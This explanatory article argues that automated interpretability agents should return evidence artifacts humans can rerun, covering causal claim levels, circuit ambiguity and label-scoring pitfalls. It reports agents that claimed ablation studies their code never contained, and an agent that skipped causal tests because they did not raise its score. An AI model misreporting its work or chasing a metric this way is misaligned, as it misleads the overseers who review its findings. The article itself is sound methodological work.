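# Requiring automated interpretability agents to produce evidence that humans can check

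## What interpretability agents produce, and what a checkable artifact adds

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers record a model's internal computations, change some of them and observe the effects, partly in the hope of catching dangerous tendencies that ordinary testing would miss. For years they did most of this work by hand, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. An interpretability agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on another model, called the target model, and reports conclusions about it. Some of those conclusions are wrong in ways that even a careful reader can't detect from the report, so some researchers want agents to provide evidence that a person can rerun and test.

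### Inside the target model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is a single position in such a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the simplest case, a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When a researcher manipulates this neuron, the model's output moves towards or away from blue things.

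Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that represent something. In a well-known example, researchers have found one direction in some language models that affects refusal. Shifting the activations one way along it makes the model refuse more requests, and shifting them the other way makes it refuse fewer. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other places that nobody has found.

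Researchers usually find features in bulk with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. At the word "Paris" in a travel diary, it might activate features for French cities, holidays and a handful of other things, and leave many thousands at zero.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out a particular task. The standard example involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. One head marks each word with the word that came before it. When "Harry" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Harry Potter", another head uses those marks to find the word that followed "Harry" last time and copies it forward, so the model predicts "Potter".

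### What each generation of tools gave its reader

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 received stretches of text with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation of what makes the neuron fire, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a class. A scoring procedure then graded the explanation. The team published its code with the labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons, so a reader could recompute a score, but no experiment supported the label itself. In OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, the team acknowledges that the vast majority of the labels score poorly and that even a high-scoring one describes only a correlation. For example, the label "fires on full stops" would fit both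 a neuron that signals that the next word needs a capital letter and one that counts sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then found high error rates even among the highest-confidence of these labels. Meanwhile, labelling became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with one openly available model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

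OpenAI's team had hoped for models that form and test hypotheses as a researcher does, and a group at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, set out to build them. Its early agents could query a system and study the replies, but they failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in the group's own benchmark, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) followed with MAIA, presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, which studies image models and writes its own experiments as short programs. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the developers describe one case. MAIA retrieved the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron, which showed people in formal dress, with close-ups of chins and necks. It listed facial expressions, chins and neckties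 as possible causes, then generated and edited images to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's response.

MAIA's final output was a description and a short label. These were good by the usual measures. Human judges preferred MAIA's labels for artificial neurons of known behaviour to expert-written ones 53% of the time. But Rott Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA "still requires human steering", because it tends to confirm its own first guess and to draw conclusions from small samples. Readers can't tell from a label whether the agent reached it in either of these ways. To check, they need the experiment logs, which the group published in a public browser alongside the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024).

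Later agents had more freedom. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA but writes free-form code, reuses variables from earlier experiments and can log any information in any format. The research agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains the components of a circuit one at a time. In each round it reads the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and proposes further experiments, with a reason for each. At the end it returns a concise description of the component and a brief summary of the key evidence.

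*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents, which propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and decide on revisions. The agents exchange plans, results and verification records as files, and the verifying agent checks that reported results trace back to completed experiments. The files are meant for the agents, which use them to communicate and to resume interrupted runs. They may not be enough for an outsider to test a given finding, but a system that already keeps such records would need fewer changes to make that possible.

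Newer agents do not always hand over more than older ones. In *AnyBottle* (October 2026), a version of MAIA runs up to 25 rounds of experiments and is then instructed to return only a description and labels.

### One finding, handed over three ways

Suppose an agent is studying the fifth attention head of the seventh layer, head 7.5, in a small language model. The agent comes to think that when a document mentions a currency early on, this head carries the currency forward to later sums of money, so that the total on an invoice in euros is also given in euros.

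The agent could report only a conclusion, such as "Head 7.5 tracks the currency of a document." A reader would have nothing to run to check this claim, and it is vague enough to be consistent with almost any result.

The agent could hand over a transcript of its work. The reader would then see that the agent looked at attention patterns on a dozen prompts, guessed at first that the head responds to numbers, changed its mind, switched the head off on 60 prompts, dropped 14 of them because the model had handled the yen badly even with the head on, and ran the test again. This is much better than one sentence, and a sceptic would want to know about the dropped prompts. Still, the reader has to work out which run produced the final figure, and the experiment may be flawed even if the transcript records it accurately. The transcript may also be hundreds of pages long.

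Or it could hand over an evidence artifact, which bundles the claim with the means of testing it:

- the claim in a narrow form: on 200 listed prompts, switching off head 7.5 lowers the share of sums with the right currency from 0.91 to below 0.45, while switching off any other head in that layer lowers it by less than 0.05;
- the 200 prompts, and the rule by which the agent chose them;
- the script, the exact version of the model, the settings and the random seed;
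- the raw outputs behind the figures.

A second person can run the script and compare the numbers. She can then replace the prompts with her own, add Swiss francs, and check whether the prediction still holds. The transcript is still needed to learn what the agent tried and abandoned, but the artifact makes it easier than the transcript does for someone else to find out if the claim is false.

### Answers that come with a witness

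Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago. LEDA, a library of programs for problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), once contained a faulty test for whether a graph can be drawn flat without lines crossing. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the test rejected some graphs that could be drawn this way. A user who got this wrong answer had no way to notice. Around 1995 the developers adopted what are now called certifying algorithms and rewrote the library's programs accordingly.

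*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying program as one that takes an input x and returns a witness w along with the usual output y. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is the right output for x.

Their opening example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness, and the checker looks at each line in turn. If none exists, the witness is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Alternating colours around such a loop would require the starting point to be both red and green. The checker only has to confirm that the loop closes, has an odd number of lines and uses only lines in the graph.

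Finding the odd cycle takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If two joined points end up with the same colour, the program traces both back to the start. The two paths, plus the line joining the points, contain the odd cycle.

The user of such a program does not need to trust it. She does not need to know that every graph without a valid two-colouring contains an odd cycle, only to understand why the odd cycle she is given rules out a two-colouring of this graph. McConnell and colleagues insist on that understanding, since a simple checker is of little use to someone who cannot see why the witness proves the answer. If the check fails, she rejects the output, whether the error is in the answer or only in the witness.

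Findings about neural networks seldom come with evidence as easy to check as an odd cycle, which proves that a given graph is not two-colourable. "Two-colourable" has an exact meaning, but "tracks the currency" has none until somebody specifies the texts, the measurement and the size of the effect. A claim about a head usually covers every text the model might read, so no finite set of runs can prove it, although a single contrary run can disprove it. Explanations of how a network works also tend to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Checking can also be slow, because rerunning an experiment on a model can take as long as running it the first time, while checking an odd cycle takes a moment.

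McConnell and colleagues admit that even for ordinary algorithms, many problems have no known certificate, and that thinking of one "is an art form that is still developing". An evidence artifact is weaker than a certificate, because a successful rerun makes a claim more credible but doesn't prove it. A failed rerun gives the reader grounds to send the claim back.

### Three questions for any finding

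Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write in *The Story is Not the Science* that a reviewer typically wants to know whether the evidence fits the claims, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold beyond the original setting.

To check that the result reproduces, someone other than the agent runs the script and should get the same figures, within a margin announced beforehand. For head 7.5, the share should be near 0.91 with the head in place and below 0.45 without it.

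A figure can be reproducible and still not support the claim. If switching off a head damages the model's output in general, for example, errors about currency are not evidence that the head handles currency. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with an attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open language model. When they set the head to zero, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.34 on questions about what a person in the text believes. The model's error in predicting ordinary text barely changed, from 7.96 to 8.05 on a standard measure, which rules out general damage as the explanation. Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a cruder problem: agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove a component to see what changes) when their code contained none.

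*Does it hold beyond the tested cases?* The 200 prompts might all be invoices, and the head might do nothing on text from a novel or in another model. Tan notes that human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study to generalise. One may want the method to work on other tasks, while another may want the insight to carry over to other models. The agent therefore has to state the range its claim covers, or the checker will not know where to test it.

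The answers to these questions can easily differ. For example, the currency finding could reproduce exactly on invoices and pass the check for general damage, but fail on bank statements.

### Why reviewing is now the bottleneck

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago and a co-author of *The Story is Not the Science*, calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, toolkits already exist, and many of the claims can be tested directly with causal experiments. Even general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code will look for a circuit on request. So by 2025, he argued in a talk, the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

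Bai and colleagues assessed 30 research outputs in the field, some by agents and some by people, and found at least one failure of reproducibility in over 90% of them. Human experts took 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one output, though this average is rough because the experts were three of the paper's own authors. At that rate, a laboratory whose agents produced a hundred findings overnight would need about 220 hours of reviewing, more than five weeks of one person's working time. Reviewing would take longer if the agents reported only their conclusions, since a reviewer would have to rebuild each experiment before checking it. Tan's group has responded by building an agent that reviews the other agents' work, but he acknowledged in the same talk that they do not yet know how to evaluate that agent either.

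## Stating the agent's claim so that a test could refute it

An agent should state its finding clearly enough that a reviewer with two hours to check it doesn't spend the first working out what it means. Suppose an interpretability agent studies a chat model and reports that "this direction is the refusal feature". The agent can give the direction as an exact list of numbers, but "is the refusal feature" is ambiguous. It might mean only that activations shift along the direction when the model is about to refuse. It might also mean that pushing activations along the direction makes refusals more common, or that the model decides whether to refuse using this direction alone. An experiment could support one of these readings and leave the others open.

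A claim that a test can refute has seven parts:

- the target model, down to the exact version;
- the population of inputs that the claim covers, with a way to draw a sample from it;
- the intervention, meaning the change that the experimenter makes inside the model (if the agent only observed the model, this part reads "none");
- the measured quantity;
- the predicted value, with a threshold beyond which the claim has failed;
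- the rival explanations, with the result that each would lead a checker to expect;
- the scope, meaning where the agent expects the claim to hold and where it makes no prediction.

Most of this list comes from recent proposals for human researchers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a one-page checklist covering the measured quantity, the alternatives not yet excluded and the limits of the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds the input distribution and the uncertainty of the result. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper with the same short title as *Position*, want researchers to test each assumption behind a causal claim or at least state what finding would count against it. Fixing a threshold in advance makes that statement concrete.

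Few published papers would meet this standard. Lin and Liu reviewed ten prominent interpretability papers and found none with a test that could have refuted its causal assumptions, and only three with a partial check. They chose the papers by hand and one person classified them, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it does suggest that agents have few good examples to copy.

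### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues start from the estimand, a statistician's term for the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. They sort estimands into the three levels of a causal scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as their worked example. Association concerns what goes together, intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

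The agent claims an association when it writes that knowing a layer's activations (h) changes the probability that the model refuses a prompt (y), or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). To test this, the researcher collects prompts and records h and y for each one. A common next step is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict y from h. If the probe succeeds, the agent may write that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. The probe could succeed because an earlier layer detects, for example, that a request concerns weapons, and that information reaches both the recorded layer and the decision to refuse by separate routes.

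Joshi and colleagues cite a real case of this kind. A probe can read a word's part of speech from the internal states of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted text almost as well as before, so the model seems to have made little use of it.

In an **intervention**, the experimenter overwrites h with a chosen value h′ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The researcher estimates p(y | do(h := h′)), where do(h := h′) means that someone set the value instead of observing it, and compares the result with the ordinary refusal rate p(y). If the two differ, the agent may write that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It can't call the direction *the* refusal mechanism, because intervening somewhere else might have the same effect. It also can't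 claim that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

A **counterfactual** claim concerns a single run. For example, when a jailbreak has succeeded on a prompt, the claim might be that the model would have refused that prompt if h had been h′. Extending the claim to other prompts takes further assumptions.

A counterfactual claim is harder to support than an interventional one, even though a network can be rerun on the same prompt with an activation changed. Joshi and colleagues explain why with Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, which has three steps: infer from the observed run everything else that contributed to it, make the change, and work out the result with everything else held fixed. Swapping an activation carries out only the second step. The other two require a model of what should stay fixed, and because each layer of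 a network feeds all the later ones, researchers have to choose what that is. Joshi and colleagues leave open when swapping an activation in a language model gives the same answer as the full recipe, and they concede that counterfactual guarantees are "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". For most findings, then, agents should be required to provide evidence from interventions and to claim no more than that evidence supports.

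### Where the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compare three common methods with the claims that researchers tend to draw from them. They place the claims for all three methods at the counterfactual level.

| Method | The usual claim | What the evidence supports | Level of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features match one unique set of concepts | A few features at a time suffice to rebuild the activations | Association |
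| Automatic feature labels | The feature corresponds to the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature activates on new text | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating this circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

Many different sets of sparse autoencoder features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Lin and Liu point to an experiment in which roughly a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. So "the features of the model" depend partly on the autoencoder size researchers choose. Automatic labels inherit this problem, and they can also score well even on features from a network with random weights.

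Circuit discovery involves an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than observation alone. But showing that a set of components is enough to shift the output doesn't show that the model needs those components, and neither sufficiency nor necessity rules out another set that would also work.

To measure how common such overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording as stronger than the method allows. The typical case was an activation-patching result described as "the circuit". The figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human supervision, and when seven models repeated the annotation independently, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The figure also falls to 47% if phrases that may only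 be convention are not counted. Joshi and colleagues say that it measures how easily readers could be misled and is not evidence that the findings are wrong. Still, an agent that learned to write from such papers will probably overstate its claims too.

A list of banned verbs wouldn't solve this. The codebook for that survey places "encodes" among the counterfactual words, while the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If careful specialists can't classify the word consistently, a reviewer is unlikely to. It is safer to classify a claim by the quantity it is about than by its verb. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) proposes much the same rule within statistics, sorting each estimand by the kind of probability needed to compute it.

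### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even evidence from the right level may fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings belong to one class if the only tests are looking at them, weighing them and picking them up, but testing them with a magnet would separate them.

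Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how large such a class can be. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it and run each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logical operations, such as AND or OR, each neuron in a circuit could be performing. The average circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations.

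Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. A network can compute XOR in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by swapping values between runs and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms got a perfect score, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. An agent that had tested only one of them would have reported, with perfect causal evidence, that it had found how the network computes XOR.

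As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

These are toy examples, as Méloux and colleagues say, and a language model might allow fewer competing explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped prompts by how common their tokens were, ran a standard circuit-discovery method three times for each group, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections.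 A researcher could easily have taken this as evidence that the models handle rare words by a separate mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other groups of tokens. Connections that had appeared in only one group's circuits helped on the other groups too, and a core common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Repeated runs on the same group also returned different circuits. They conclude that the method picks one circuit from a set of equally valid ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they built small models that contained two mechanisms, and the tests found both. The tests could still have missed very small differences or specialisation inside a single component.

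*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. In underspecification, which mostly affects methods that only observe, many descriptions fit the same recordings. The remedy is to restrict in advance what kinds of explanation are admissible. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the remedy is to run more targeted interventions. If several explanations still remain, the agent should report the whole class of them. For a circuit, an agent can run the discovery method several times, keep the connections that recur in most runs, and write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

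Nearly every claim should include the rival explanation that the method would have found something anywhere. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because they had not corrected for running thousands of comparisons. The same paper reports that a probe could predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive from a copy of BERT with random weights. As an easy control, the agent can repeat its analysis on 20 randomised versions of the network. If the method finds nothing beyond chance, the real network is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of ranking first.

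### The refusal sentence, rewritten

Here is "this direction is the refusal feature" as a full claim. The model, the direction v and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Target model | Chat model M, version 2.1, layer 14 |
| Inputs | Single English requests for help with a crime; 400 drawn at random from a list of 5,000 |
| Intervention | Remove the part of the activations that lies along v, at every token |
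| Measured quantity | Share of requests that M refuses, according to a fixed classifier |
| Prediction | The share falls from 0.96 to about 0.15; the claim fails if it stays above 0.30 |
| Rival 1: any such change disrupts refusal | Removing a random direction would then also lower the share; the claim predicts that it stays above 0.90 for each of 20 random directions |
| Rival 2: v marks criminal topics, not refusal | M would then still refuse to reveal its confidential instructions; the claim predicts that these refusals also fall below 0.30 |
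| Scope | Version 2.1, single English requests of these two types; no prediction for jailbreaks or other languages, or on whether another direction would work as well |

Suppose a checker writes 400 new requests that fit the description, removes v and finds that the model still refuses 0.52 of them. The claim has failed, and chance can't explain the result, because with a true share of 0.15 and 400 requests, the standard error is only about 0.02. The agent may then make a weaker claim, that removing v cuts refusals by a little under half, but this is a new claim and needs a new test. The same result could not have refuted the original sentence, which gives no number to compare with 0.52.

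The rival explanations matter as much as the threshold. If the share of refusals fell to 0.12 on requests about crimes while the model still refused to reveal its instructions 88% of the time, v would look like a marker of criminal topics, and the main prediction would have come true for the wrong reason.

An agent could fill in the form and still make a claim that almost no result would refute. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections may turn into boilerplate, and a language model can easily produce plausible boilerplate. A threshold of 0.95 in the example above would let almost any result pass. A reviewer can catch this before running anything by checking whether each rival predicts a result on the other side of its threshold. A rival that predicts the same numbers as the claim belongs under scope, as an alternative that the agent hasn't excluded.

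### If a method works, why ask for more?

Some interpretability researchers think much of this is irrelevant. In the pragmatic view that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others, researchers should pick a measurable task that stands in for their real goal and judge a method by how well it does on that task. This approach has had successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters, and adding a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse. On this view, a user who wants only such results has no reason to care whether the direction is unique or which level of Pearl's scheme it belongs to.

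Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task counts only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. They list methods that stopped working when conditions changed, including edits to a model's knowledge that came undone when someone rephrased the question, steering directions that had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that failed on new kinds of text. They accept that untested success may be enough for exploration. Before a safety-critical deployment, though, someone has to know why the method works and when it will stop working, and can see which assumption to check if the claim names its assumptions.

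The reply is convincing about the failures but less convincing about the proposed remedy. A pragmatist could have found each failure by testing on a wider range of inputs, without causal vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues also admit that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict such failures. Méloux and colleagues consider it legitimate to give up on a unique explanation, provided that the researcher says what the explanation is for.

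The two camps disagree mainly about two parts of the form, the rivals and any claim to uniqueness. A pragmatist who wants to use v still has to know which version of the model it works on, for which inputs, and how much it changes the refusal rate. She can leave out those two parts as long as she uses v only on inputs like the ones in the test. A defence against jailbreaks doesn't meet that condition, because attackers keep writing prompts that the developers haven't tried.

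## Checking descriptions in words by what they predict

Much of what interpretability agents report is short descriptions in words, such as "this feature responds to dates in official announcements", with no threshold or measured quantity. People can test such a description by using it to make predictions. A person or another model that has never seen the feature's activations reads the description and some new text, then guesses where the feature fires (has an activation above zero). Anyone can check the guesses by running the same text through the target model. If the guesses are no better than chance, the description is either wrong or too unclear to use.

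### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The guesser, or judge, is usually a language model, because a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of features to label. Researchers score its guesses in three main ways.

In simulation, the judge guesses how strongly the feature fires at every token. Bills and colleagues used this method to score their labels for GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 read a label and a passage and predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the score measured how closely the predictions rose and fell with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and guesses unrelated to the neuron's activations score about 0.

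In detection, the judge only decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "bank" in texts about rivers, and an agent labels it "texts about rivers". The judge could do well at detection if the other passages aren't about rivers. It would do badly at fuzzing, because the label doesn't indicate which word the feature fires on.

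Suppose a judge uses a label to predict which of 100 sentences a feature fires in. The feature fires in 50 of them, and the judge gets 85 right. Guessing would get about 50. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 0.036, so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, and the label clearly beats chance. But if a rival label scored 80 on another 100 sentences, the agent couldn't claim that its own label is better, because the margin on the difference between two such scores is about 10 points. Reducing the margin on one score to 2 points would take about 1,200 sentences.

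A balanced test also makes the label look more accurate than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose the judge missed 8 of the 50 firing sentences and wrongly accepted 7 of the 50 others. In ordinary text, the feature might fire in only one sentence in 100. Among 10,000 sentences, the judge would then find 84 of the 100 that activate the feature and wrongly accept about 1,390 others, so only about 6% of the sentences it picked would be correct. The label may still be a fair summary of what the feature responds to, but it is too imprecise to use for finding sentences that activate it.

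The choice of sentences matters too. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video" but actually responds to recorded evidence. Their agent discovered the mistake when it tried sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature. Random sentences would probably not have exposed the mistake. A score therefore means little unless the agent also reports how many sentences it used, how it chose them, what share of them activate the feature, and which model was the judge.

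### Why more careful labels scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi, a library from EleutherAI that is the standard pipeline for labeling features. Delphi shows a language model some texts on which a feature fires, asks it to describe the pattern, and scores the answer by detection and fuzzing. They took the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and checked Delphi's labels against criteria such as clear scope and attention to edge cases. By their count, 19 of the 50 labels failed.

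Seven of the failed descriptions were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input, although the feature seemed to concern what the model would write next. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". The last three were unclear or far too long. The two researchers applied their own criteria, and 50 features is a small sample, so the true failure rate could be from about a quarter to a half.

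They then built an agent that could do more than read examples. It could write sentences that should or shouldn't activate a feature, look at weak activations, steer the model and score its own drafts. They also asked human interpretability researchers to write labels with a similar set of tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge throughout. On 27 features that all three had labelled, the average scores were:

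| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The labels hardly differ on the embedding score, a third automatic measure. Delphi and the agent each had the best label for 13 features, and the humans had the best label for one.

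One of the features shows that the humans did not do sloppy work. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label was that it fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This scored 59%, not much better than guessing. A judge who applied the longer label correctly would accept every sentence containing "so far", just as with the shorter one. Unless many of the non-firing sentences contained "to date", the extra clauses should have lowered the score very little. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications confused the judge.

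They also suggest why careful people write such labels. A feature's strongest activations often show a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. A label that also covers these weaker activations is more accurate but harder to use as a rule.

In another case the score measured the wrong thing. A human expert found that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%, because detection measures how well a label predicts where a feature fires and ignores the feature's effect. About 15% of the features examined were of this kind. Checking such a label requires a causal test, such as strengthening the feature and reading what the model then writes. The agent had a tool for that but rarely used it, because the results did not raise its score.

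Parkhamchuk and Payne take these results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, since many features may have no clean one-sentence description. The scores may also reflect the limits of the single judge they used, since a stronger model or a patient person might have applied the longer labels correctly. Either way, detection and fuzzing are better for rejecting bad labels than for ranking decent ones. When a decisive claim depends on a label, a person should also apply that label to a few dozen sentences.

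A single pass mark for all features would be a mistake. The best labels averaged 91.6% for features that fire mostly on one token and 76.7% for features that fire on many different tokens. These averages come from only five features each, but they suggest that a score of 77% could be poor for one feature and close to the best available for another.

### The score that an untrained network gets

Even a high score may have little to do with what the target model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

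Even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find features that fire on particular words, and such features are easy to label. The labels may correctly predict where the features fire, but they aren't evidence that the network learned anything in training.

Labels need the same randomised control as other claims, with the autoencoder settings, judge and type of sentences unchanged. If the labels average 85 on the real model and 83 on a random copy, the agent can claim that they predict when features fire, but not that they describe concepts the model has learned. If they average 60 on the random copy, the agent has a much better case that they describe learned concepts.

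A control that takes less work is to give the judge the label of some other feature. If the judge still gets 70 sentences out of 100 right, the sentences are easy to tell apart without the correct label, and the agent should compare its score of 85 with 70 instead of 50.

### Models that describe activations in free text

Labelling features one at a time is slow and limits the findings to features the autoencoder learned. Some researchers have instead trained language models to take activations as input and write about them directly. These activation readers come in two main types.

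Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced the activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how it works. The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its training consists of about a million examples that pair saved activations with the desired answer, such as a fact about the instructions the model had received or the words around the saved position. In use, the target model processes a prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at the last few tokens. The oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens, and a piece of code adds the saved activations to the oracle's own at those placeholders:

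r̃ = r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Here h is the activation from the target model, r is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and s sets the strength and is normally 1. Only the direction of h matters, because the formula rescales it to the length of r. The oracle then answers the question, for example "What is the secret word in this text?"

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a text z of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from z alone. Both copies are trained to minimize the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation.

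Training that started from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the team first taught the verbalizer to reproduce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the preceding text, and the reconstructor to turn those summaries back into activations. The rebuilt activations then captured 30–40% of the variance in the real ones, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

By default, either type of reader outputs only a conclusion, a fluent statement about the target model with no experiment behind it. Running the reader again on the same activation only shows whether it gives the same output. An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but investigators use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. A natural language autoencoder does come with a measure of reconstruction quality, but this applies to the whole text, not to individual sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues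 acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims about the input text in their autoencoder's descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, since those claims are easy to verify. A substantial share were false, and training did not reduce that share. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once.

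In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The verbalizer had recovered that the passage reveals somebody's real name, but it made up the names.

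The explanations were still informative, since another judge that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The share of unsupported claims also probably overstates how much the autoencoders invent. The judge that checked the claims compared them only with the text, so it would have counted a correct statement about the model's plans as unsupported.

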